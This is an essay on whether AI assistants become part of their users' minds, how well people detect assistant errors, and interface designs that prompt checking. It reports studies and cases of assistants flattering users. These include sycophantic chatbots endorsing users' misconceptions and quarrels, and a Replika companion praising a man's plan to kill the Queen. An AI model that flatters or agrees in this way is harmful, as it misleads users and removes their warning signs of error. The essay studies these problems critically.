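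Among the evidence that models judge their own knowledge poorly is a 2024 study in which they put their confidence at 80 to 100% whether or not they were right. Newer models may judge themselves better, but the argument holds as long as they sometimes state falsehoods with confidence. It applies only weakly to stored content, because the model's poor judgment of its own knowledge hardly matters when an assistant returns a note word for word.

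The argument also depends heavily on the word "well-used". A careless user meets Clark and Chalmers's condition by believing every answer, because the condition concerns what a person does. Twin Otto should not trust his entry for 51st Street, but he does, and Clark and Chalmers count it as his belief. If the argument is right, assistants become part of the minds of people who use them badly. This result is uncomfortable but not absurd, since credulous people do end up with more false beliefs. Careful users may also accept some answers automatically with good reason, as the nurse did when she converted pounds to kilograms.

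Sterelny's objection about shared space suggests that people need to be vigilant even when using a notebook. Parsell (2005), in *The cognitive cost of extending an evolutionary mind into the environment*, sets out the evolutionary reasoning behind it. Animals that live in groups gain from both cooperating with and deceiving one another. In one of Sterelny's examples, a young baboon sees an adolescent dig up a tuber and screams as if under attack. Its mother chases the adolescent away, and the young baboon gets the tuber. Detecting a trick like this requires working out what others want and believe. Humans depend so much on information from other people that they must constantly guard against deception, and Sterelny concludes that using outside resources takes mental effort. If these resources demand so much attention, people can hardly endorse them automatically.

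Parsell replies that the guards need not take up attention. A brain that works like a neural network might detect suspicious information as a by-product of processing it. People can also rely on their surroundings for some of the guarding, as when a password protects a diary. Endorsement can then remain automatic, much as in Clark's account of precision weighting.

An assistant's user relies on her provider for much of this guarding, but the provider has its own interests. Cloud-Otto's app sent him where its maker's commercial policies led. Other people can also influence the assistant's answers, because an assistant that searches the web may repeat what they publish there. The user therefore has less reason than Otto to be relaxed. If she is relaxed anyway, Sterelny's argument shows that she is taking a risk, but not that the assistant is outside her mind. Sterelny later calls the extended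 mind picture "not false" and treats its examples as limiting cases of the many ways in which people's surroundings support their thinking.

Chalmers gave a lecture in 2024. Aarhus University's *Does Generative AI Extend the Mind?* announced that he would discuss when generative AI can extend the human mind. Robophilosophy's *Keynote by David Chalmers* quotes him as saying, "As social AI systems become increasingly agent-like, they will decreasingly extend the mind". His claim applies most obviously to companions and robots, but assistants are also becoming more like agents.

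Being an agent might disqualify an assistant from holding a person's beliefs, because agents have beliefs of their own. If a colleague tells Otto where the museum is, we would naturally say that she knew the address and he learned it from her. The more an assistant resembles a colleague, the more natural it becomes to describe it the same way. But Clark and Chalmers allowed in 1998 that a spouse or a waiter might hold some of a person's beliefs, and an assistant need not be more of an agent than they are. Unless Clark and Chalmers were wrong about those cases, being an agent is not enough to disqualify an assistant.

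Delegation gives a better reason to expect Chalmers's prediction to come true. Suppose LLM-Otto tells his assistant to buy a museum ticket and order a driverless taxi. He arrives at the museum without retrieving its address, which guided only the assistant's actions. He is like a passenger, who doesn't believe everything the driver knows. As assistants take over whole tasks, their users will retrieve and endorse information less often. The prediction could come true for this reason even if agents can sometimes be part of another person's mind.

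### Bad parts of a mind

A resource can meet all four conditions and still harm its user. In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, Nguyen describes a kind of trust that closely resembles automatic endorsement, in which a person relies on something without thinking about whether it is reliable. A climber trusts a rope this way, and someone who trusts an online calendar goes to the events it lists without checking them. A person can trust something and still occasionally doubt it, because Nguyen defines trust as a general disposition not to question. New Statesman (2021) describes this trust as letting something drop "into the background of your life".

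People can also rely on things they don't trust. A person crossing a muddy field full of gopher holes has to put her weight on the ground, but she checks it before each step. So heavy use of an assistant doesn't prove that its user trusts it.

Nguyen thinks people use this trust to make outside things part of their own agency. That would explain why they feel betrayed when a rope or a calendar fails, as they do when their own hands or memory fail. Nobody has time to question everything, so some trust of this kind is unavoidable. But it gives a resource "a direct line into one's reasoning", whether or not the resource deserves it. Nguyen notes that a climber with an old rope needs to know that particular rope's history, which she can't learn from the maker's good intentions. Similarly, an assistant's good record under last year's model may be weak evidence that the current model is reliable.

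Osler's main example is Jaswant Singh Chail, who broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle on Christmas Day 2021 with a loaded crossbow, intending to kill the Queen. In the weeks before, he had discussed the plan with Sarai, a companion chatbot made with the app Replika. He believed he was an assassin of the Sith, the villains of Star Wars. Sarai told him that it was impressed, that his plan was wise and that he was well trained. Doctors later judged that he had psychosis.

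Osler argues that Chail's delusion was distributed across him and his chatbot, Sarai, which was always on his phone, adapted to him and helped him develop his plan. She treats such integration as a matter of degree and doesn't commit herself to Clark and Chalmers's stronger claim. A diary could have stored the plan, but it would not have answered when he asked whether Sarai still loved him. The chatbot was both a record of his thoughts and something like a second person who agreed with them. Psychiatrists have long observed that people often do not act on their delusions. Osler speculates that Sarai's agreement made Chail's delusion seem part of a shared reality and so helped turn it into action. One case cannot establish this, and he might have gone to Windsor without the chatbot.

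The case shows that past endorsement gives little protection. Chail had endorsed the belief that he was an assassin before Sarai repeated it to him, so on this point he is more like Otto than someone who asks an assistant a factual question is. A chatbot that repeats a user's own ideas approvingly can do well on the fourth condition because it adds so little of its own. Osler doubts that better fact-checking will solve the problem, because a chatbot cannot check much of what people tell it about their lives. When she told Claude that her mother was hiding a huge inheritance in a Swiss vault, it accepted the story and suggested ways to recover the money.

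Whether something is part of a mind is therefore a separate question from whether it should be. Prejudices and false memories are part of people's minds, but that does not make them good. The first question still matters in practice. *The Ethics of the Extended Mind* (Clowes, Smart and Heersmink) connects the extended mind with concerns about mental privacy, manipulation and agency. If LLM-Otto's saved conversations are part of his memory, someone who reads them without permission is in a sense reading his mind, and a company that alters them is altering what he remembers, whatever its legal duties.

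Record and Miller defend a responsibility to check technology. This responsibility conflicts with the criteria for extending a mind. A driver who follows her phone's directions without thinking meets the criteria better than one who also reads the road signs, but she is also more likely to turn onto a road that closed last week.

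## Whether users can tell when an assistant is wrong

Clark's defence of unreflective trust depends on unconscious monitoring, which needs errors that leave a sign and feedback about which answers were wrong. A driver whose phone sends her onto a closed road may pass a warning sign, and she will soon get feedback when she meets a barrier. Andrada's careful user checks consciously, but she also needs signs, because she can't look up every answer and would otherwise have no way of choosing which to check. Much of the dispute about automatic endorsement therefore depends on what assistants' errors look like to users.

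### How much a warning sign is worth

Suppose that an assistant gets 5% of its answers wrong, and that some warning sign, such as an oddly vague sentence, appears in 60% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. In 1,000 answers, the numbers come out like this:

| | Wrong answers | Right answers | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With the sign | 30 | 95 | 125 |
| Without the sign | 20 | 855 | 875 |
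| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

An answer with the sign has a 24% chance of being wrong (30 out of 125), compared with about 2% for an answer without it. A user who looked up only those 125 answers would catch 30 of the 50 errors, compared with about six if she looked up 125 answers at random.

More generally, let *e* be the error rate, *s* the share of wrong answers that carry the sign, and *f* the share of right answers that carry it. The chance that an answer with the sign is wrong is then:

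*es* / (*es* + (1 − *e*)*f*)

If the sign is equally common in right and wrong answers, this equals *e*, so seeing the sign leaves the chance of error at 5%. In that case, monitoring the answers can't help, whether it is conscious or not. The user can only consult another source or decide how far to trust the assistant as a whole.

The same sign is less useful when the assistant makes fewer errors. At an error rate of 1%, six wrong answers and 99 right ones would show the sign, so an answer that showed it would have only a 6% chance of being wrong. After dozens of false alarms, the user might well start to ignore the sign.

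### What a wrong answer looks like

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how well people can judge whether a model's answer is right from the way the model explains it. They showed people answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o, each with the model's explanation, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. They also extracted each model's confidence in its answers, which users don't normally see. For multiple-choice questions, this was the probability the model gave to the option it chose.

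The 122 people who saw ordinary explanations were more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' own confidence was higher for the right answer in 75 to 78% of such pairs. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling which were right.

Most of the participants knew little about the topics, and Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so the experiment is a poor guide to how often people go wrong in ordinary use. The models are also old. The gap still shows that the models contained better signs of possible error than their readers received.

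Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, argue that nothing inside a language model distinguishes true continuations of a text from false ones, and that users come to accept plausibility in place of evidence. Their claim about models is hard to reconcile with the results above, since a model with no such internal difference could not do better than 50%. Their claim about users is stronger. A search engine returns several documents, so readers can compare their sources and check whether they agree. An assistant combines them into one fluent answer, which removes many of the signs that readers used to rely on.

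One might expect people to spot more errors if they could see a model's reasoning. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high-school graduates eight very hard maths and science problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each problem came with an answer from the model DeepSeek R1, and four of the eight answers were wrong. Groups of 25 people saw different kinds of explanation and judged whether each answer was correct:

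| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Answer and the model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Answer and a summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Answer and an argument in its favour | 74.0% | 58.0% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning persuades people without informing them. Their figures are slightly more favorable for the full reasoning, which raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 percentage points without raising acceptance of wrong ones. The argument written to defend the answer raised acceptance of both. The groups were small, so all of these differences are uncertain.

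People who saw the full reasoning also said whether it had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. About 56% of the answers were wrong when people found the reasoning unhelpful, compared with 45% when they found it helpful (calculated from the published figures). Unhelpful reasoning was therefore only a weak warning sign. If an assistant were wrong 5% of the time, a sign of that strength would raise the chance of error to only about 6%.

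Knowing the subject helped much more. Among people who saw only the answers, those who said they knew the solution at once judged 80% of the answers correctly. Those who said they could not solve the problem judged 47% correctly, about the same as chance. But some familiarity with a subject may not be enough. In *Human-AI Interaction* (2026), students assessed several models' solutions to digital circuit problems. On seven of the questions, students marked a wrong solution as correct in 68% of their judgments, apparently because the explanations were plausible.

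### How well the models of 2026 signal doubt

An assistant could warn users of possible errors by indicating when it is unsure. Researchers call a model calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. To help users spot errors, a model must also be less confident when it is wrong than when it is right. A model that was right 95% of the time and attached "95% confident" to every answer would be perfectly calibrated, but its users would get no warning of any particular error.

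Recent models differ widely in average confidence. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six leading models on judging the ages of the people who had written three answers. Claude Fable 5 was right 94% of the time with an average confidence of 67%, so it was underconfident. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 76% of the time with 87% confidence, and GPT-5.6 Sol was right 63% of the time with 64% confidence. The other three models did about as well as chance or worse, with average confidence from 73% to 88%. A user who took these figures at face value would have trusted these three more than Claude Fable 5, the most accurate model. This was a single unusual task, and the averages don't show whether any model was less confident when it was wrong.

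*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that, on multiple-choice questions, models were generally about as confident in wrong answers as in right ones. Their confidence also depended on who had supposedly given the answer. For some wrong answers, it was close to zero when the answer was attributed to the user but as high as 60% when it was attributed to the assistant. Asking an assistant whether it is sure of what it has just written may therefore be a poor test. The internal probabilities that Steyvers and colleagues extracted were more informative, so how informative confidence is seems to depend a good deal on the model and on how one measures it.

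Even a good signal of a model's uncertainty may not improve users' decisions. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people answered difficult medical questions with help from a language model. They got 65.7% right without an estimate of the model's uncertainty and between 61.7% and 64.8% with various kinds of estimate, but the difference was not significant. One participant reported checking information carefully on the web and feeling very confident, but got half the questions wrong.

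The earlier experiments by Steyvers and colleagues suggest that people mostly had no better answer to replace one they doubted. When the wording of an explanation matched the model's confidence, people became better at judging which answers were right, but their own answers did not improve. Across the multiple-choice experiments, people who departed from the model's answer were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

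### When agreement hides the error

Disagreement is one of the few warning signs that people get without effort. If an assistant contradicts something a user believes, she has a reason to check who is right. Sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter its user, removes this warning just when she is mistaken.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) shows that a perfectly rational user can be misled. In a made-up example, a woman believes that a machine prints either only even numbers or odd and even numbers equally often, and she considers the two equally likely. The second is true. She tells an assistant that she suspects the numbers are all even and asks for examples of the machine's output, and it picks even ones. Each even number is twice as likely if her suspicion is right, so after five of them, a rational person who took them for a fair sample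 would be 97% sure that the machine prints only even numbers. A single odd number would have refuted her, but the assistant never supplies one. Better reasoning about the evidence would not help her unless she also realised that the assistant had selected it to match her suspicion.

Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Saboteurs*, tested whether people notice when an assistant endorses their misconceptions. They asked 24 novices to improve two machine-learning programs, each with four planted mistakes. The novices used a chatbot that endorsed their misconceptions for one program and a chatbot that corrected them for the other. In conversations involving a misconception, they relied on unhelpful advice 47.4% of the time with the agreeable chatbot and 3% with the other. They did significantly worse with the agreeable chatbot, but 71% said they had noticed no difference between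 the two, and on average they rated both as equally helpful and reliable.

The novices could see how well each program was performing. A poor score showed that something was still wrong, but not whether the fault lay with the chatbot's advice, their own idea or a planted mistake they had not yet reached.

In personal matters, people may even come to trust an assistant more when it agrees with them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In one, people read about disputes in which online readers had blamed the narrator, and imagined being the narrator. In the other, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with an assistant over eight rounds. After these conversations, people with a sycophantic assistant were 25% more convinced that they were in the right and 10% less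 willing to make amends than people whose assistant did not simply take their side.

Across the two experiments, people rated the sycophantic responses 9% higher in quality and trusted the sycophantic assistant 6 to 9% more. The differences are modest, and nobody knows who was at fault in the real quarrels. But in the invented disputes, people placed more trust in advice that most readers would have thought wrong. The sycophantic assistant also mentioned the other person less often, so it left out much of what might have prompted doubt.

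### Finding out afterwards

People who can't tell from an assistant's answers that it is wrong could still learn this from outcomes. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants answered 30 questions, mostly about science and probability, and then discussed five of them with an assistant. The researchers told the assistant which answer to argue for. For some participants, it was right on the first four of these questions, and for others it was wrong on all four. On the fifth, it always argued against the participant's own answer.

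In the first two experiments, the fifth question was one that participants felt very unsure about. In the third, it was the one they had answered correctly with most confidence, so the assistant was always wrong. The table shows how many people the assistant won over on that question:

| Experiment | Told the right answer after each question? | Assistant had been right four times | Assistant had been wrong four times |
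| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Second | No | 90% | 89% |
| Third | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Third | No | 38% | 48% |

People who received feedback relied much less on an assistant that had misled them. Without feedback, the assistant's record did not significantly affect how much people relied on it. People trusted the assistant highly from the start, and their trust fell only when they saw evidence of mistakes.

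People without feedback noticed some errors. In the third experiment, they felt confident about the first four questions, and on these they adopted the assistant's answer in 81% of disagreements when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. But resisting some of its false claims did not make them more wary of it on the fifth question. In the second experiment, people had some idea that the consistently wrong assistant was unreliable. They rated it 4.0 on a seven-point scale for how often it made mistakes, against 3.0 for the accurate one, but followed it just as readily. Clark imagined almost the reverse case, in which Temp2 stops relying on her thermometer without noticing that she distrusts it.

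Five conversations, most of them a minute or two long, leave little time for the slow learning Clark describes. The assistant was also trying to persuade people, which ordinary assistants mostly don't do. The experiments therefore don't refute Clark, but they provide no evidence that unconscious monitoring works without feedback.

Accurate feedback can also mislead people. In the third experiment, two thirds of the people who had seen the assistant proved right four times then gave up a correct answer, although people in this experiment had on average been 95% sure of that answer. The assistant's good record led them to trust it when it was wrong, much as Twin Otto's good experience with his notebook sends him to 51st Street.

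A fourth experiment suggests that a good record increases people's reliance on AI assistants more than on human advisers. After the assistant had given four right answers, more than 90% of participants accepted its answer to the last question, compared with 55% when it had been right only half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, not a significant difference.

Outside the laboratory, feedback varies with the task. A programmer finds out at once if an assistant's code crashes, but if the code runs and rounds tax payments wrongly, she may not find out until an audit. Jones and colleagues point out that advice about money, diet or careers takes a long time to show results, and that a job application can fail for reasons unrelated to the assistant's help. Many questions about history, politics and personal relationships never get a definite answer.

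### Whether reliance weakens the ability to check

If users need knowledge of a task to spot an assistant's errors, relying on the assistant could gradually make them less able to do so. Someone who no longer practises a task may lose the skill she needs to check the assistant's work.

The most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors before and after their clinics introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the results. Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations (226 of 795). Afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without the AI (145 of 648). This matters for oversight because doctors need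 the same skill to find growths that the AI misses.

According to HMP Global Learning Network, a medical publisher, the 95% confidence interval for the fall in detection ran from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Budzyń and colleagues concluded only that continuous exposure to AI "might reduce" detection when AI is not used.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* summarises the published criticisms. The patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect how many adenomas there are to find. Budzyń and colleagues did not report how long the doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they search for growths. The study included only nineteen doctors. If they had lost skill, one would expect the number of adenomas per examination and the detection of advanced growths to fall, but neither fell significantly. Differences between patients could matter a great deal, since the odds of finding an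 adenoma were 3.6 times as high in patients aged 60 or over. The analysis adjusted for age and sex, but other differences may remain.

Cash, Kelly and colleagues, in *Is AI making us stupid?* (2026), treat the study as a sign of skill decay and note that access to the AI was randomly assigned in the later period. Sánchez classes it as a before-and-after comparison, which is open to confounding. Both descriptions can be correct, because randomly assigning the AI among later patients doesn't make those patients similar to the earlier ones.

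Cash and colleagues expect people to lose skills that they hand over entirely, but think basic abilities such as attention and working memory may hold up better. They stress that the effect depends on how people use AI. In an experiment they describe, high-school students practised maths with an AI tool that would solve the problems for them. These students did better than other students during practice but worse in a later test without AI. Students who used a version that tutored them without giving away the answers did no worse in the test than students who had never had AI.

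A newer trial found no lasting loss among doctors. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. They counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp (a growth on the bowel lining) of 5 millimetres or more:

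| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients where needed, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change from the first period to the last in either group. The odds ratio for the experienced doctors was 0.93 (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). Budzyń and colleagues had estimated a ratio of 0.69, so the Norwegian interval excludes a fall that large but not a smaller one. The result for the less experienced doctors is less certain because some of them performed few examinations in the last period.

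Pedersen and colleagues think timing may explain the disagreement. Their doctors had stopped using the AI by the last period, whereas those in the earlier study were still using it for other patients. Working without it may feel different to a doctor who has come to expect its help, and the effect might wear off once the AI is gone. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegian doctors may never have relied on the AI much, since it did not improve their results, and people are unlikely to lose a skill they keep using. Either way, the Polish and Norwegian results leave open what happens to people who rely heavily on AI for years.

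Evidence from other technologies is mixed too. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites research in which pilots who used automation kept their manual flying skills largely intact but got worse at keeping track of the flight, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next. Pilots need those last three skills to catch a computer's mistakes. But the paper also cites two reviews, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which calculators improved students' skills. A student with a calculator still has to decide which calculation to do, whereas an assistant can take over the whole problem.

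### Learning the habits of a model that changes

A defender of unreflective trust can reply that most experiments study people who have only just started using the assistant. A lawyer who has used one for a year may know that it summarises contracts well but sometimes invents cases, and may become suspicious of an invented case without thinking about why. This kind of learning is plausible, since participants who received feedback in Jones and colleagues' study adjusted their trust within four conversations. General training may not be a substitute for such experience. Sánchez describes a trial in which wrong advice from a language model still misled doctors who had been trained to use AI.

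The lawyer would probably learn slowly, however. Suppose she asks ten questions a day, 5% of the answers are wrong, and she eventually finds out whether the answer was right in one case out of ten. In 100 working days she will discover five errors. If 60% of errors carry the warning sign from the earlier example, she will see it in three of them. With an assistant that is wrong only 1% of the time, she would need 500 days to see three examples.

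By then, she may be using a different model. Jones and colleagues, for example, used GPT-4.5 in their first experiment but had switched to GPT-5 by the fourth because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. A model can also change while the product keeps its name. Bo and colleagues recall that in April 2025 OpenAI had to reverse an update to GPT-4o, then the default model for many ChatGPT users, because the update had made it excessively sycophantic. The new version would have misled a user who had learned to take the old version's agreement as a good sign.

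Knowing the subject helps users catch errors for longer than knowing how a particular assistant behaves, because assistants change. If a lawyer knows the leading cases in her field, an invented one will look unfamiliar whichever model produced it. If she has noticed that the assistant becomes vague when it is guessing, that observation may be useless after the next update. This makes the possible loss of skill more serious, because heavy reliance on the assistant might weaken the subject knowledge she would still need after the model changes.

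### Where unreflective trust is defensible

On this evidence, unreflective trust is easiest to defend when a person knows the subject, sees the results quickly and can easily fix errors. A programmer who asks for short pieces of code and runs them against good tests is in this position. She can accept each piece without studying it because the tests will expose most mistakes, and over time she may learn which requests tend to go wrong.

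Accepting an assistant's answers automatically is hardest to defend when someone new to a subject asks a question and acts on the answer only once, as when choosing a pension or deciding whether a symptom can wait. She knows too little to notice an error, and she will see the outcome too late to learn anything useful from it. If she asks for advice about a quarrel, an assistant that wrongly takes her side may also gain her trust.

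A user who could never spot an error may still do best to accept the answers of an assistant that is much more accurate than she is. Clark's reason does not apply to her, because her brain is not regulating anything. She depends instead on other people having tested the version she is using on questions like hers.

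## Assistant designs that prompt checking where it is needed

A man who looks after his elderly mother asks an AI assistant for the time of her next hospital appointment (which he saved last week), a summary of her contract with a care agency, and the right dose of her painkiller. If the assistant answers all three equally fluently, he will probably believe all three. If it makes him confirm every answer, he will work more slowly and may start clicking past the confirmations without reading them. By Clark's standard, the assistant will also be equipment rather than part of his mind while it keeps him on guard. Its designers can avoid both problems only if they can get him to check just the answers that need it.

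### Noticing a tool without stopping work

Interface designers often aim for tools that people use without noticing, which philosophers call transparent. Wheeler, in *Between Transparency and Intrusion in Smart Machines*, thinks this aim is risky when the tool contains AI, because AI sometimes classifies things differently from people. In one experiment he cites, a neural network that had learned to recognise cars failed to do so after researchers altered the pictures too slightly for a person to see. He then imagines a supermarket trolley whose handle displays a colour for how healthy each product is, using categories that a neural network has learned. A shopper who responds to the colours without noticing them will buy different food because of the network's odd classifications, with no chance to disagree.

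Wheeler looks for a "sweet spot" between constant interruption and automatic acceptance, and takes road signs as his model. A driver on her way to Edinburgh Castle reads the sign consciously and keeps driving, but she can object if it points somewhere she knows to be wrong. He also describes a device that researchers clipped to shopping trolleys. Its lights showed how far a product had travelled, and a cartoon face showed how the shopper's choices compared with other people's. Shoppers said it slowed them down but did not disturb their shopping. They scanned more alternatives when the face was neutral or unhappy than when it was happy, so the device prompted more checking when their choices could be improved.

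The road sign works best for a driver who already has some idea where the castle is. A stranger to Edinburgh reads the sign just as consciously but follows it anyway, as Twin Otto follows the entry for 51st Street. People who notice an output can disagree with it, but they may not know enough to see a reason to. Wheeler cites a study which suggests that people in the stranger's position need more help. Reicherts and Rogers studied chart-making software and concluded that ordinary point-and-click controls suit familiar tasks, while a conversational interface that prompts and guides people suits unfamiliar or open-ended ones.

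Some philosophers hold that a tool must go unnoticed to be part of its user's mind. If they are right, a designer who makes an assistant noticeable prevents it from being part of the user's mind. Smart, Andrada and Clowes reject this requirement in *Phenomenal Transparency and the Extended Mind*, so on their view a designer could aim for Wheeler's sweet spot and the assistant could still be part of the user's mind.

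### Asking for the user's answer first

A person who commits to an answer before seeing the machine's will notice if the two differ. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested this idea along with two other "cognitive forcing functions", which are obstacles meant to make people think. Its 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had less. A simulated AI picked out the right ingredient in 75% of the pictures. In some versions, participants saw its suggestion and an explanation at once. In the forcing versions, they had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion. Here is how often they picked the right ingredient to replace:

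| Pictures | No AI | Suggestion at once | Forcing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Those the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| All | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of right choices when the AI was wrong, but participants still followed the wrong suggestion 48% of the time, compared with 64% without forcing. It made almost no difference to the overall share of right choices. The averages imply that participants did slightly worse with forcing when the AI was right, at about 67% against 72%. Anyone who had always accepted the AI's choice of ingredient would have got 75% right. Forcing is therefore worth using only where following a wrong suggestion does more harm than rejecting a right one.

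The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer asking people to answer first over a delay. Participants rated the forcing versions as more complex, and they did best on the AI's mistakes with the versions they liked and trusted least. Among people who enjoy effortful thinking, forcing raised the share of fully correct swaps on the AI's mistakes from 2% to 11%, but among the others it rose only from 3% to 6%, which was not significant. Shaw and Nave found that people who enjoy effortful thinking were already less likely to accept wrong answers, so forcing may help less among the people who are more likely to accept them.

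Assistants that carry out longer tasks often propose a plan first, which gives users an earlier chance to object. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) asked 214 people to review an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. Before judging the work, one group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan. A second had to say what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

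The group that looked for assumptions accepted flawed work significantly less often than the group that imagined changes, but none of the three groups differed significantly from the people who had no exercise. The claim in the paper's abstract that the assumptions exercise "most effectively reduced overreliance" is therefore true only in comparison with the other exercises. A further analysis that adjusted for differences between participants and tasks linked that exercise to less accurate feedback than no exercise. Participants thought the what-if exercise more helpful, although the people who did it accepted the most flawed work, so a company that chose between these designs by asking its users would probably choose the wrong one.

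### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Explanations and sources interrupt nobody, since users can ignore them. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) tested both on 308 people, who each answered eight factual questions with help from a fictional assistant. The questions were ones that most people get wrong, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. The assistant was right half the time, and nobody learned during the experiment which answers were right:

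| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept an answer whether it was right or wrong. Sources alone led them to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones.

The best design still depends on how often the assistant is wrong. In the experiment, people got 52.6% of the questions right with sources alone and 51.5% with sources and an explanation. If people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates from a more accurate assistant, adding the explanation would lead to more right answers overall as long as the assistant was wrong less than about 43% of the time, because most of the extra answers people accepted would be right. A designer who wants the most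 right answers overall would then include the explanation, but one who worries about a few disastrous errors might leave it out.

Only 119 of the 308 participants ever opened a source. When the assistant was wrong, people who opened one got 37.0% of the questions right, compared with 24.2% for people who had sources but did not open them. Across all the questions with sources, those who opened one took about twice as long. Participants chose whether to click, so part of the difference may reflect the kind of people who click. Some participants said that just having links made an answer more credible. That did little harm here, because the links led to real and mostly accurate pages, but in ordinary use links to poor sources could be just as reassuring.

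Visible contradictions also helped people reject wrong answers. Three of the assistant's twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves. In one, the assistant stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave Brazil's population as 213 million and the continent's as 430 million. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. With only three contradictory explanations, the difference could partly reflect the particular questions. Designers could reveal contradictions by, for example, having the model answer the same question several times and showing where the answers disagree, though this would miss any mistake that the model makes every time.

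Records of real conversations suggest that assistants seldom give users much to inspect. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analysed 489,283 exchanges with several assistants from 2023 to 2025. In about three quarters of them, the user was replying to an answer containing a claim or recommendation that could in principle be checked. Of those answers, 31.9% appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.33% contained a web address. The records may be missing some links that users saw on screen, though probably not enough to explain the gap.

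Users questioned or disputed 28.7% of these answers. That is more than one might expect if they endorsed whatever they read, but it doesn't show whether they questioned the answers that needed checking. The records also include only what users wrote to the assistant, so someone who searched the web without mentioning it would count as accepting the answer. A user who typed "Are you sure?" would count as checking it, even though she was asking the same system that might have made the mistake. If the assistant replied with the relevant passage, she could check the answer better with the same effort.

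### Showing where the model is unsure

An assistant can also tell its users how likely it is to be wrong. Earlier experiments found little evidence that this improves people's answers, but the form of the warning does affect what they do. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* compared three displays on difficult medical questions. One group saw a single uncertainty bar for the whole answer, a second saw a diagram with a score for each step of the argument, and a third saw the answer with its uncertain words shaded red. Each group had 48 people, and another 48 saw no display.

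The shaded words made people agree with the model more often, in 73.0% of cases compared with 67.4% without a display. Perhaps the unshaded words looked already verified. The diagram reduced web searches from 34% to 25% of questions, and people also opened fewer of the links provided.

The diagram did seem to direct people's searches, however. People who saw it searched on 34% of the questions the model got wrong and 16% of those it got right, while people without a display showed no significant difference. But people with the diagram still accepted about 52% of the model's wrong answers, the same as people without it. The questions were hard, so a web search may not have told them enough to settle the matter, and prompting people to check an answer doesn't help if they can't carry out the check.

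### Interrupting only for serious mistakes

In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) had 24 people do short writing tasks with an ordinary chatbot and with six deliberately awkward ones. One required prompts of at least 20 words, and another required users to draft a response before seeing the chatbot's. A third blurred its text unless the user held down the 1, 2, 9 and 0 keys together, and a fourth showed its text for only 15 seconds at a time. The last two gave one sentence per turn or replied only with questions. Chen and Gero had also tried shaking the text and capitalising random letters, but dropped both because they made it too hard to read.

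All six made the work slower and harder, but they also made people feel more strongly that the finished text was their own. This complicates the designer's dilemma a little, because an obstacle that makes the assistant feel less like part of the user may also strengthen the user's sense that the result is their own work. Chen and Gero did not measure whether people caught more errors. They concluded that friction helped when people put the extra effort into the writing, and hindered them when they put it into meeting the interface's requirements. Holding down four keys, for example, takes effort that doesn't help anyone judge a claim.

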